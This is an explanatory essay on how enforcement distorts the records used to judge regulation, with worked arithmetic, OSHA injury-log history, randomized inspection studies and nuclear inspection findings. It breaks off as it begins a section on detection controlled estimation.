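# Measuring whether regulation works when enforcement changes the records

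## How enforcement changes the records used to judge it

Regulatory evaluation is the study of whether a government's rules, and their enforcement, reduce the harm that prompted them. A workplace-safety agency wants fewer injuries, a tax authority wants less evasion, and an environmental agency wants cleaner air. These agencies judge their success using records such as injury logs, audit results, violation counts and incident reports. Legislators use much the same records when they decide whether to renew a programme by extending its legal authority or budget after its term ends.

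Enforcement helps produce the records used to judge it. An inspector's visit may make a factory safer, but it may also lead the manager to log injuries that previously went unrecorded, or frighten the manager into leaving some out. The agency also probably chose that factory because something about it already looked bad. Any of these can contribute to a later rise or fall in recorded injuries, so the cause can't be determined from the count alone.

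### What regulators count

Cary Coglianese wrote a 2012 paper for the OECD on measuring regulatory performance. According to a notice of its publication, *Two papers on regulatory performance (OECD)* (2012), the paper discusses the kinds of measure available and how hard it is to attribute a change in welfare to a change in regulation. The OECD project he contributed to arranged the measures in a sequence from inputs through processes and outputs to outcomes, as Daniel Walters summarised it in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World*. The OECD meant the sequence for judging rule-making procedures, but it fits an inspectorate with little change.

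Inputs are the budget and the staff. Activities are the work the staff do, such as inspections, warnings and fines. Compliance is whether firms follow the rules, and outcomes are the injuries, illnesses or losses that the rules are meant to prevent. A budget shows that a programme has a chance of working. A count of inspections is a useful measure of effort, but an agency can double its inspections without preventing any accidents.

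Compliance is a closer measure of whether regulation works, but it isn't sufficient, as Coglianese explained in a later report for the Penn Program on Regulation, *Listening · Learning · Leading*. A rule rests on a theory about what causes the harm, and if the theory is wrong, firms can obey perfectly while the harm continues. His example is the airport identity check, where passengers comply and feel safer, but a would-be terrorist can obtain a false card. Firms can also find ways to satisfy a rule while still contributing to the problem. Even some outcomes are only steps toward others, as when less air pollution leads to less asthma.

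So the measure closest to the final harm matters most. An essay on evaluation in The Regulatory Review gives the same advice and ranks the ways of expressing the result: net benefits if the evaluator can put everything into money, then cost per unit of improvement, then the change in the problem alone. But net benefits and cost-effectiveness both depend on an estimate of how much the harm fell, so an error in that estimate makes them wrong too.

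Practice lags behind the advice. A paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University cites Rainey and Chun's finding that regulatory agencies are less likely to use outcome measures to gauge their accomplishments. The Food Standards Agency, a British food regulator, published research on how regulators judged their own change programmes. Their methods included complaints data, accident reports, and the number and results of enforcement cases. Enforcement cases are awkward to count as outcomes because more cases could mean more wrongdoing, harder-working investigators, or both.

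### The recorded rate

A little algebra makes the ambiguity exact. Let Y be the true rate: how often the harm or violation happens, whether or not anyone records it. Let d be the recording share, the fraction of true events that reaches the regulator's records. The figure a regulator usually sees is the recorded rate, R:

R = Y × d

Write 0 for the period before enforcement and 1 for the period after it. Then

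R1/R0 = (Y1/Y0) × (d1/d0)

The regulator wants to know the change in actual injuries, Y1/Y0, but observes the change in recorded injuries, R1/R0. If the share of injuries recorded stays constant, d1/d0 equals 1 and the two ratios agree, however incomplete the records are. They differ only when that share changes. A log that consistently captures 10% of injuries understates their number but still shows accurately whether they are rising or falling.

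Suppose 100 harmful events happen in a year and 40% of them are recorded. A new inspection programme cuts the number of events to 80 but also persuades firms to report more fully, so 60% are now recorded. Recorded events rise by a fifth, from 40 to 48, even though actual events fell by a fifth. Someone looking only at the records could conclude that the programme had failed.

Suppose instead that the programme has no effect on safety, but firms that fear a penalty stop recording some events. The true number of events stays at 100, while the share recorded falls from 40% to 32%. Recorded events therefore fall from 40 to 32, a 20% drop that looks like an improvement in safety but is due to concealment.

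| | True events | Recording share | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Harm falls, reporting improves | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| Harm unchanged, reporting worsens | 100 | 32% | 32 |

A modest rise in reporting can hide a real reduction in harm. If harm falls by a fifth, from 100 incidents to 80, and the share recorded rises from 40% to 50%, the count stays at 40. If the share rises further, the count goes up.

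The change in recorded events depends on both the change in harm and the change in the share of events recorded, so the records alone can't determine either one. Outside knowledge of the recording share can narrow the possibilities. If recorded events fell by 20%, and a check of firms' files suggests the share is now between 0.8 and 1.25 times what it was, then dividing the ratio of recorded events, 0.8, by each limit puts Y1/Y0 between 0.64 and 1. Harm therefore fell by somewhere between 0% and 36%, and a better check of the files would narrow that range.

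The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between places. In 2012 the energy regulator in the Canadian province of Alberta commissioned a review to compare the province's pipeline safety with that of other jurisdictions. *Listening · Learning · Leading* recounts that the reviewers concluded they could not compare the leak statistics, because each jurisdiction had its own requirements about which incidents a company must report. So d differed between jurisdictions even without any concealment.

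The formula is simplified. It counts every entry as a real event, though a log may also contain mistaken or duplicate entries, and it treats all events alike. If a firm starts to log every minor scratch but hides amputations, its overall recording share could rise while the share for the most serious injuries collapses. Where severity varies, an evaluator does better to apply the formula separately to each grade of harm.

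### Three routes from enforcement to the record

Enforcement can alter the numbers by changing what firms do, by changing what people write down, and by deciding whom the regulator examines.

Lawmakers intend enforcement to change what firms do, and that change acts on Y. Part of it is deterrence, in which the true rate falls because firms expect the regulator to catch and penalise them. Deterrence can affect firms that no inspector has visited, if they hear what happened to a competitor. Another part is direct correction, as when an inspector notices that a machine lacks a guard and the owner fits one.

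Enforcement can raise or lower d by changing what people write down. An inspector who asks to see a firm's files gives it a reason to keep them properly, and a rule that punishes failure to report should also raise d. But a fine for each recorded incident gives people a reason to leave incidents out, as does a bonus for a clean year. Much also depends on who keeps the record. When the regulated firm keeps it, as employers do with injury logs, the party with most to lose from an entry decides whether to make it. When the regulator's inspectors record violations, d depends on how hard they look, how much they know and what their managers reward.

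The choice of whom to inspect also changes d, even if firms behave the same and nobody writes anything false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms are breaking a rule, and an agency can make 100 visits and never misses a violation. If it picks firms at random, it should find about 10 violators. If it then learns to identify a high-risk group of 200 firms, 60 of them violators, and picks at random only from that group, it should find about 30. Recorded violations and the violation rate among inspected firms have both tripled, although there are still 100 violators.

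This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the firms inspected differ from those not inspected. If an agency inspects the worst firms, comparing them with the rest will make inspection seem to go with more harm. Voluntary schemes tend to look more effective than they are, since, as *Listening · Learning · Leading* notes, the firms that sign up may already be inclined to make the investments that the scheme encourages. Timing also matters, because an agency that sends inspectors after an unusually bad year will often see a better one next, even if the inspections had no effect.

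The remedy is to choose firms for inspection by lottery, so that inspected and uninspected firms are alike on average. But this sends inspectors to some low-risk firms when they could have visited dangerous ones. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* urges governments to use risk analysis to aim inspections where non-compliance could do most harm. It also reports that over half of OECD members do not allow enforcement authorities to base their activities on risk criteria. The OECD's advice is sensible for preventing harm with a limited staff, but the more closely an agency follows it, the less its inspection results represent the whole industry, unless it sets aside some visits for firms chosen at random.

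The ways enforcement changes records also reinforce one another. If an agency uses this year's reports to choose which firms to inspect next year, inspectors will visit firms that report candidly rather than those that report nothing. The inspections then add to the candid firms' records, making them look even riskier.

### What it takes to separate them

Even if an evaluator had the true injury figures, a fall from 100 to 80 would not prove that the programme worked. The industry might have shrunk, or firms might have bought safer machines for other reasons. The evaluator needs to compare the result with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same firms over the same period without the programme. If injuries would have fallen to 80 anyway, the programme achieved nothing, but if they would have risen to 110, it prevented 30 injuries, more than the fall of 20 suggests.

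Evaluators must estimate what would have happened to regulated firms without regulation (the counterfactual), because nobody can observe it. A randomised experiment does this best, because the firms not selected for regulation provide a comparison for those that were. Where random assignment is not possible, statisticians try to imitate it. They may match each regulated firm with a similar unregulated one, compare the change over time in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated group (difference-in-differences), or compare firms just above and just below the threshold at which a rule begins to apply.

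Coglianese (2015), in *Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence*, quotes Malcolm Sparrow, a scholar of regulation, as saying that agencies "should not feel obligated to prove causality". If the problem is shrinking, an agency might reasonably declare success and move on to the next one. Coglianese grants that causal evaluation is hard and that no agency can do it for everything, so the dispute is about which programmes to evaluate, when and how often. Sparrow's position seems right for an inspector deciding where to go next, but it is much weaker for a legislature deciding whether to renew a programme, because the legislature has to know what it would lose by letting the programme lapse.

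But a good estimate of the counterfactual does not correct a bad outcome measure. Randomising inspections removes the selection effect but not the change in recording. If a flawless lottery decides which firms are inspected, and inspection cuts true injuries by 20% but raises the share of injuries recorded by half, the inspected firms will log 20% more injuries than the uninspected ones. The experiment would correctly measure the effect of inspection on logged injuries, but not on true injuries.

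An independent outcome measure helps here, meaning a measure of harm that someone other than the regulator collects and that is not used to decide enforcement. Hospital admissions are an example, if the agency does not choose its targets from them. The measure need not be complete. Suppose a fifth of injured workers go to hospital, both before and after the programme. If true injuries fall from 100 to 80, admissions fall from 20 to 16, which gives the correct ratio of 0.8. If the regulator's own records rose from 40 to 48 over the same period, a ratio of 1.2, then dividing 1.2 by 0.8 shows that the share of injuries recorded grew by half. The two series together therefore show how both injuries and recording changed, but only if enforcement did not affect the share of injured workers who go to hospital. An employer who treats injuries on site to keep them quiet would break that assumption.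 Who collects the data therefore matters as much as what they collect, and Coglianese lists whether the regulator or a third party should do the measuring among the questions any assessment has to answer.

### Why targets make it worse

Records drift for many innocent reasons, but they are especially prone to distortion when someone's budget, bonus or reputation depends on them. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), the psychologist Donald Campbell stated as a general law that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Both parts of the law apply to a regulator. Firms and officials may falsify or reclassify entries, which changes d. They may also concentrate on whatever the indicator covers and neglect the rest, so even an accurate record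 gives a false picture of the whole.

In a reprint of the paper (Campbell, 2011), Campbell credits "the needed skepticism" to sociologists who study how crime and suicide statistics are produced. But he also defends researchers who keep using measures they know are partly biased, provided they do so critically.

The economist Charles Goodhart had reached a similar view from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, the statistical relationships that central banks had relied on were breaking down. Some decline was to be expected in years of oil shocks and high inflation, but Goodhart recalls in an account reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, in what he meant as a throwaway line, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone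 tries to use it for control. In enforcement, the regularity is the link between records and harm, which holds only while the share of harm that gets recorded stays constant.

Neither law gives the size or timing of the damage. A target might shift the recording share by 2% or by half, and either would be consistent with both laws. They are a reason to check for damage, and they suggest caution about rewards. *Listening · Learning · Leading* quotes the public-management scholar Donald Moynihan, who advises agencies not to attach "high-powered incentives to goals you can only imperfectly measure". Most of a regulator's goals are of this kind. The decision to renew a programme is itself such an incentive, and a strong one where officials can present a low number of recorded problems as proof of success.

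When a record has changed since enforcement began, it is useful to ask whether the change came from firms' conduct, the way the record was made, or the choice of whom to examine, and what evidence could separate that cause from the others. A general suspicion of official statistics is less helpful to an evaluator.

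## Workplace injuries: employer logs and random inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has enforced workplace-safety law in the United States since 1971, and it relies on injury records that employers write themselves. Covered employers must log job-related illnesses and injuries that need more than first aid. Each year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a sample of employers and uses their logs to calculate national injury rates. At a House Committee on Education and Labor hearing on underreporting, the chairman said accurate records help OSHA allocate its resources, target its inspections and evaluate its success. An employer who leaves out an injury therefore affects both where OSHA sends inspectors and how well OSHA seems to be doing.

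### The records check of 1981

When Thorne Auchter became head of OSHA in 1981, the Reagan administration wanted lighter regulation, and several members of Congress told him they favoured abolishing the agency. According to the Department of Labor's *Thorne Auchter Administration, 1981-1984*, OSHA began exempting firms with good safety records from safety inspections and targeting those with poor records.

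Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), described the procedure in *Assuring Accuracy in Employer Injury and Illness Records* (1988). An inspector who arrived at a factory for a targeted safety inspection first used the employer's injury log to calculate the lost-workday rate, the yearly number of injuries per 100 full-time workers that led to days off or restricted duties. If the rate was below the national average for manufacturing, the inspector left without looking at the factory. About half of OSHA's targeted safety inspections ended this way in fiscal year 1984.

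The average was 4.2 in the period GAO examined. A plant with 200 full-time workers and nine lost-workday injuries would have had a rate of 4.5 and received a full inspection. Omitting one injury from the log would have lowered the rate to 4.0, and the inspector would have left without doing one. A plant with a rate of 10 would have had to hide more than half its injuries to avoid a full inspection, so the temptation was greatest for plants just above the average.

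The records check did not apply to every industry, and some states that ran their own safety programmes did not adopt it, so researchers had a comparison group. In *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, Ruser and Smith (1988) used four statistical models and data on 3,059 plants that had not been inspected. They compared the change in reported injury rates after 1981 in plants potentially subject to the check with the change elsewhere. Other things being equal, reported rates fell by 5–14% in the plants potentially subject to the check. GAO cites the same article for a figure of "as much as 7 percent", so the lower half of the range may be safer to quote.

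Because these plants were uninspected, the fall can't be the direct result of an inspector getting a hazard fixed. They differed from the other plants in that they now stood to gain from a low number in the log. In terms of R = Y × d, the natural reading is that d fell.

But a manager can also get below the average by preventing injuries. As GAO notes, Ruser and Smith acknowledged that the records check might have made employers pay more attention to safety, in which case some of the fall was real. The recession of the early 1980s is another possible cause. Injury rates usually fall in recessions because firms hire fewer inexperienced workers, and if dangerous industries cut hiring more than safe ones, their rates would have fallen more even without concealment. Comparing similar plants in different states guards against this better than comparing dangerous industries with safe ones. On the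 other hand, a plant that expected to escape a full inspection might have become careless, and the resulting rise in true injuries would have hidden some of the underreporting.

Looking at injuries that are hard to conceal could separate these explanations. Amputations should have fallen along with strained backs if plants had become safer, but much less if managers were editing the log.

### What closer checks of the logs found

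In 1987 OSHA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics sent officers to about 200 manufacturing worksites in Massachusetts and Missouri to reconstruct the employers' logs from medical records, workers' compensation reports and interviews with employees. GAO analyzed the results and found that employers had under-recorded lost-workday injuries by about 25% overall, although the sample was too limited to represent the country.

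Much of the underrecording was probably due to confusion, since 31 of the 70 employers who had failed to record some injuries had also recorded injuries that they didn't need to. At 9% of the worksites, however, the omissions were either wilful or large enough to cut the recorded injury rate significantly or bring it below the national average.

The audit's 25% is compatible with Ruser and Smith's 5–14% because the audit measured how many injuries were missing from the logs for any reason, while Ruser and Smith estimated how much one policy changed reported rates.

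Officers cited 75% of the employers in the audit for recordkeeping violations, but only 8% of OSHA's inspections in fiscal year 1987 found any. In most of those inspections, the employer probably had no log at all. The audit visits took an average of 40 hours, compared with 10 for a typical targeted inspection. The number of recordkeeping violations OSHA finds therefore depends heavily on how long its officers spend looking.

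OSHA also began to test whether a low injury rate in the log meant a safe workplace. From January 1986, its inspectors fully inspected every tenth worksite on their target list, regardless of the rate in its log. GAO reviewed all 148 of these inspections at eight OSHA offices. Fifty of the worksites had below-average injury rates and would not have been physically inspected under the old procedure. Inspectors found at least one serious violation at 60% of these 50, compared with 76% of the worksites at or above the average. A low rate in the log was apparently weak evidence of a safe workplace, though the inspections measured violations rather than injuries.

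In 1984 and 1985, OSHA proposed a total of $17,000 in fines against eight employers for significant recordkeeping violations. In the next 21 months, it proposed more than $10 million against 65 employers. One of them, a meat-packer fined $690,000, had twice satisfied inspectors who looked only at its injury log. In March 1988, OSHA told its inspectors to walk through the hazardous areas of every worksite they visited, so employers had much less to gain from recording few injuries.

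After OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor recordkeeping, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled, the economist David Levine told a House subcommittee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). These plants are unlikely to have become twice as dangerous in a few years. OSHA's policies had probably lowered the share of injuries that plants recorded early in the decade and raised it at the end. An evaluator who trusted the logs would therefore have credited OSHA with an early drop in injuries and blamed it for the later rise.

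### Why injuries fall after an inspection

After an inspection, a citation for poor records can make a plant's injury log more complete, while the wish to avoid another visit can make the same log less complete. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), who studied a lottery that OSHA used to assign inspections, describe both effects in the online appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. They say the extent of this bias is unobservable.

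Even with perfect logs, a fall in injuries after an inspection might be due to chance. If 1,000 identical plants each average ten injuries a year, and their yearly counts differ only by luck, about 80 of them will have 15 or more injuries in any one year. Those 80 will average about 16. If OSHA inspects exactly those plants and the inspections achieve nothing, they will average about ten injuries the next year, a fall of nearly 40%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group chosen for an extreme result will usually be closer to the average when measured again.

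Regression to the mean may have affected some early research on OSHA. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, suggest that it could account for the size of the effect in a 1981 study, which found that citations reduced the days lost to injury by 23% in plants with more than 200 workers. Levine gives a similar warning about OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise employers with good safety systems. A firm needs a below-average injury rate to join. If 100 average firms adopt the recommended methods and the methods do nothing, some will still have a lucky year. Only those firms can join, and their records will show an improvement.

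Before anyone had studied randomly assigned inspections, economists tried to correct for these problems statistically. Gray and Scholz (1991), in *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. Injuries fell by 22% over the next few years in plants that OSHA had inspected and penalised, while inspections without a penalty seemed to have no effect. The records check may partly explain this difference, since many of the inspections without a penalty ended after the inspector checked the injury log.

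The estimated effect of inspections also depends on how researchers correct for the way OSHA chooses plants. In *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, Gray and Mendeloff (2002) report that an ordinary regression showed a 15% reduction in injuries from a penalty inspection in 1979–85. A model that allowed for OSHA choosing plants where injuries were growing faster showed a 22% reduction. For 1992–98, the two methods gave reductions of about 1% and 7%. Because the choice of model can determine whether the estimated reduction is negligible or useful, there is a strong case for choosing plants by lottery.

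### California: insurance claims instead of logs

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In a study published in *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 others that were eligible but not chosen. They matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region. If several qualified, they chose the one with the closest number of employees.

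The researchers measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the employers' logs. Workers' compensation is insurance that pays for medical care and lost wages after an injury at work. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival.

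The estimates are imprecise. The published 95% confidence interval for injuries is −0.177 to −0.021. These figures appear to be logarithms, since their midpoint corresponds to a 9.4% fall. If so, the true fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%. For costs, the range is about 8% to 40%.

Levine told Congress that the design was the "gold standard" for evaluation, but the Department of Labor's review of the paper rated the causal evidence as moderate. Cal/OSHA had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the full list it had drawn them from. They could not identify the eligible firms that had not been chosen, so they built a comparison group from uninspected firms in general. The review treats the study as a well-conducted nonexperimental one and notes that injuries in the two groups had been at similar levels and had followed similar trends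 before the inspections. The random selection still removes the worst problem, because Cal/OSHA did not pick these firms for having had a bad year. But the matched firms may have differed from the inspected ones in some way that the researchers could not see.

Levine used workers' compensation claims, arguing that an OSHA inspection doesn't change the incentives for recording them. This is plausible, because injured workers have money at stake and insurers have their own reasons to keep track. But federal inspectors have had instructions since 1986 to check logs against other records, including workers' compensation reports, so a manager who wants to keep an injury out of the log has some reason to discourage a claim as well. An inspection could also raise claims, if it leads a firm to document injuries properly or makes workers more aware of their rights. In that case, the true fall in injuries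 would be larger than 9.4%.

The claim costs fit a real reduction in serious injuries better than the concealment of minor ones. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and if firms had hidden them, the average cost of the remaining claims would have risen. The estimates imply that it fell by about 18%, because total cost fell by 26% and the number of injuries by only 9.4%. This isn't conclusive, because a few very expensive claims can move the total, and an employer can also cut costs by bringing injured people back sooner on light duties.

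The study covered single-site firms with at least ten employees in dangerous industries in one state. Levine said it did not examine inspections that follow complaints or accidents and could not measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces.

### The federal lottery: 3% or 9%?

Unlike the Californian study, the federal study had a list of the workplaces that were in the random draw for inspection but were not picked. From 1999 to 2014 OSHA ran a programme called Site-Specific Targeting. Until 2011 it collected injury figures directly from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year through a survey called the OSHA Data Initiative. It put the workplaces with the highest injury rates on target lists. Local offices often could not inspect every workplace on their list, so they entered the number they could inspect and OSHA's software picked that many at random.

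Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research, summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces in inspection lotteries from 2001 to 2010. Being chosen for inspection reduced injuries involving days away from work by an average of 3% over the inspection year and the next three. The p-value was 0.07, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect. Arnold Ventures calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

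The result sounds much more impressive in the abstract of the published article by Johnson and colleagues, which reports that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. This figure and the earlier one can both be right because they measure different things.

The 3% is an intention-to-treat estimate. It compares all the workplaces that the lottery chose with all those that it did not choose, whether or not an inspector ever came. This preserves the fairness of the lottery, since inspectors might skip certain kinds of workplace. But it understates what an inspection does, because some chosen workplaces never had one and some of the others had one later. The appendix to the published article gives the share that had received an inspection under the programme by the end of each year:

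| Years after the lottery year | Chosen | Not chosen | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0% | 18 |
| 1 | 73% | 6% | 67 |
| 2 | 76% | 17% | 59 |
| 3 | 78% | 24% | 54 |
| 4 | 78% | 28% | 50 |

Arnold Ventures adjusts for only part of this. About 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected within the four-year window, so it divides the 3% difference by 0.8 to get a reduction of roughly 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. It calls this estimate conservative because 24% of the workplaces not chosen were also inspected in the following three years. If those inspections prevented injuries too, they made the comparison group safer and shrank the measured difference.

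The published study also followed workplaces for longer, covering the lottery year and the next four. Its sample was somewhat different, with 16,141 entries on the target lists and some workplaces listed in more than one year. Its intention-to-treat estimate was only slightly larger, at about 3.5%. Most of the gap between 3% and 9% therefore comes from converting the effect of being chosen into the effect of an inspection.

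A rough calculation from the table shows how. An inspection late in one year can have little effect on that year's injuries, so the calculation assumes that the effect begins the following year. The difference in inspections between the two groups is then 0, 18, 67, 59 and 54 percentage points over the five years, an average of about 40. If that difference reduced injuries by 3.5%, an inspection would reduce them by 3.5/0.4, or about 9%.

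This conversion makes the estimate larger but no more certain. The standard error on the 3.5% was 1.7 percentage points, so the result only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. By the same rough arithmetic, the effect of an inspection could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 17%, a range that the 9% figure alone doesn't show.

The difference between the estimates may not matter much to someone deciding whether the inspections are worth paying for. Arnold Ventures puts the average cost to OSHA at about $3,400 per inspection. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs society about $53,500 in 2018 dollars. Preventing 0.8 injuries would then be worth about $43,000, and preventing 2.4 would be worth about $128,000. Employers' costs of fixing hazards would reduce the net benefit, but OSHA's spending is small compared with even the lower figure.

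### Did firms simply report less?

The federal study's one serious weakness is that its injury survey was not an independent measure of outcomes. Employers reported the figures to OSHA, which used them to choose whom to inspect. The California study had independent data but lacked the federal study's true comparison group, employers that were in the inspection lottery but were not selected.

To account for this, the researchers used injuries involving days away from work as their main outcome, because employers misreport serious injuries less often than minor ones. The survey also left out the smallest workplaces, where underreporting is more common. When the researchers excluded workplaces that OSHA had cited for recordkeeping violations, in case those firms had started to report more fully, the estimated reduction rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4.0%.

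The last check mainly addresses inspections that make logs more complete. It does little about firms that learned to hide injuries and escaped a citation. It also makes the randomly chosen workplaces slightly less comparable to the others, because inspectors are more likely to cite workplaces they visit. The exclusion removed about 7% of the chosen workplaces and 4% of the others.

Employers can also affect the chosen outcome, because giving an injured person a desk job can turn an injury with days away from work into one with restricted work. Gray and Mendeloff show that in manufacturing generally, injuries with restricted work rose substantially after the mid-1980s, while the decline of the 1990s came from injuries with days away. If inspections encouraged such reassignments, serious injuries would seem to fall when only their classification had changed.

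The researchers also checked whether firms were reporting injury rates just low enough to stay off the target lists. If many had done so, workplaces would have clustered just below the cutoff, and the researchers found no cluster. But OSHA changed the cutoffs from year to year and applied them to injury rates from two years earlier, so a firm could hardly have known what rate to aim for. Firms that underreported injuries in the hope of staying off the list would not have created a cluster, so the test rules out precise manipulation but not cruder underreporting.

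Li and Singleton studied the same programme by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff for the main target list. They found that an inspection reduced the rate of injuries involving days away, restricted work or job transfers by about 20% in the following calendar year, but they found no effect in later years or on other injury rates. OSHA had used the rate that fell to draw up the list, so the fall could be a sign that firms were changing what they recorded, although noise could also have hidden a fall in the other rates.

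They offer four reasons to doubt that underreporting explains their result. Two, already described, are that employers reported before OSHA had set the cutoffs and that there was no cluster below them. The third is that inspectors audit past records, which may deter cheating. The fourth is that when OSHA returned to workplaces within a year, it cited only 0.32% of those above the cutoff and 0.35% of those below it for recordkeeping violations. But GAO's comparison of 8% with 75% suggests that routine inspections were not good at finding such violations, at least in the 1980s, which makes these low rates less reassuring.

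Inspections probably do prevent injuries. The Californian result used claims that firms had less reason to manipulate, and the federal estimate points in the same direction. But the two estimates, 9.4% and 9%, are so close partly by luck, since both have wide margins of error. A better study would match workplaces in the federal lottery to their workers' compensation claims. Levine asked Congress for something like this when he urged regulators to partner with agencies that hold such data.

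### The fall in deaths since 1970

Supporters of OSHA often point to a much larger change. In *Testimony of Professor David Michaels* (2018), Michaels, who ran OSHA from 2009 to 2017, told a House subcommittee that work killed an estimated 14,000 people in 1970, or 18 per 100,000 workers, and that the rate had since fallen to 3.6. He credited employers, workers and safety professionals as well as OSHA. But he cited the figures while arguing for strong standards and enforcement, and a listener could easily have given OSHA most of the credit.

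Deaths are harder to hide than injuries. Michaels notes that the statistics on deaths are considered reasonably accurate, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that its survey picks up only 40–70% of workplace injuries. So although the 1970 figure is an estimate, a change in recording is unlikely to explain an 80% fall. The difficulty is estimating how far the death rate would have fallen without OSHA.

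Inspections can account for only a little of it. Michaels himself said that OSHA and its state partners had enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 159 years. If each inspection reduced harm by 9% for five years and visits were spread evenly, about 3% of workplaces would benefit at any time, and total harm would be about 0.3% lower. OSHA concentrates on dangerous workplaces, so the actual reduction should be larger. Gray and Scholz estimated that all of OSHA's enforcement reduced injuries by about 2% in their sample of large factories, although they found a 22% reduction at the plants that OSHA penalised.

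According to Gray and Mendeloff, the injury rate in manufacturing fell by about 25% in the 1990s, when the estimated effect of inspections was weakest. Something other than visits from inspectors must have caused most of that fall. Gray and Mendeloff couldn't clearly explain why inspections had become less effective.

Several things besides OSHA could have reduced workplace deaths. New machinery is often safer than old machinery, and the cost of workers' compensation gives employers a reason to prevent accidents even without inspections. People may also have moved into safer kinds of work. Suppose half of all workers are in jobs with 30 deaths per 100,000 and half are in jobs with 6, for an average of 18. If the dangerous jobs shrink to a fifth of the total, the average falls to 10.8 even though no job has become safer. A fair test of OSHA's contribution would account for changes like this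 and for how quickly deaths were already falling before 1970.

These calculations leave out two ways in which OSHA might have had a larger effect. One is through its standards, which Michaels considers the agency's most effective tool because most employers try to obey them without an inspection. He points to the near disappearance of new hepatitis B cases among healthcare workers after OSHA's standard on bloodborne infections, and to the decline in grain explosions after its standard for grain handling. These examples are more persuasive than the national death rate because each links a specific rule to a specific harm, but they are still before-and-after comparisons.

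Comparing workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with those not chosen can't detect deterrence if the threat of inspection makes both groups behave better. Johnson and colleagues compared uninspected workplaces just above the cutoffs with those just below, which had faced a lower risk of inspection, and found no difference in later injuries. However, OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the target list until an inspector arrived, so many may not have known their risk had gone up. Publicity may be a stronger deterrent. Michaels cites research by Matthew Johnson, which found that after OSHA issued press releases about violations, nearby firms in the same industry improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need at least 40 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

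So the fall in deaths could mean that OSHA saved many lives, or that it contributed modestly to a decline that had other causes. The fall is therefore weak evidence for any particular budget or inspection programme.

### Choosing whom to inspect next

OSHA's reliance on employers' figures also affects how well it uses its inspectors. In The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania criticised the agency for scheduling proactive inspections using only the injury rate each workplace had reported for the previous year. This sent inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", workplaces that were safer than they looked, while they missed grave dangers elsewhere. Regression to the mean is one reason to expect this, since some workplaces with the worst rates have only had a bad year.

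Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to look for a better way to choose which workplaces to inspect. Their models used several years of injury data and each workplace's size, industry, location and inspection history. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they were still urging OSHA to adopt such methods.

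The estimates come from a period when firms were responding to the old rule. A model that relies on reported injuries would again give firms a reason to report fewer of them, as the records check did in 1981, and firms might learn which entries lead to an inspection. Using several years of data would make the system harder to manipulate but would not remove that incentive.

OSHA already had a partial remedy in Site-Specific Targeting. Each year it added to the target list some workplaces that had reported very low injury rates or had not answered the survey, to check the reliability of their data. This made underreporting injuries or ignoring the survey a less reliable way to avoid an inspection. It also gave OSHA some evidence of how much its records were missing, which it could not have got by inspecting only firms that reported many injuries.

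## Nuclear plants and offshore platforms: estimating what inspectors miss

Employers write the injury logs that OSHA relies on, but at nuclear plants and offshore platforms the regulator's own inspectors record the violations. Inspectors have less reason than employers to leave something out of the record, but they can overlook violations. When an inspector reports none, the plant or platform may have been obeying the rules, or the inspector may have missed a violation.

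The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors in the United States. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) compared what inspectors in the NRC's four regions found between 2000 and 2012. The number of lower-risk findings varied more between regions than the number of serious ones. NRC officials suggested that inspection hours might explain the differences, but the region with the fewest reactors and the fewest inspection hours had the most lower-risk findings. Its plants may have been worse, or its inspectors may have recorded problems that inspectors elsewhere let pass. The NRC had not comprehensively analysed the causes of these differences.

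### Detection controlled estimation

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a statistical method for separating violations from their detection. He applied it to American reactors in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) and named it in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990). Economists have also used it to study tax evasion.

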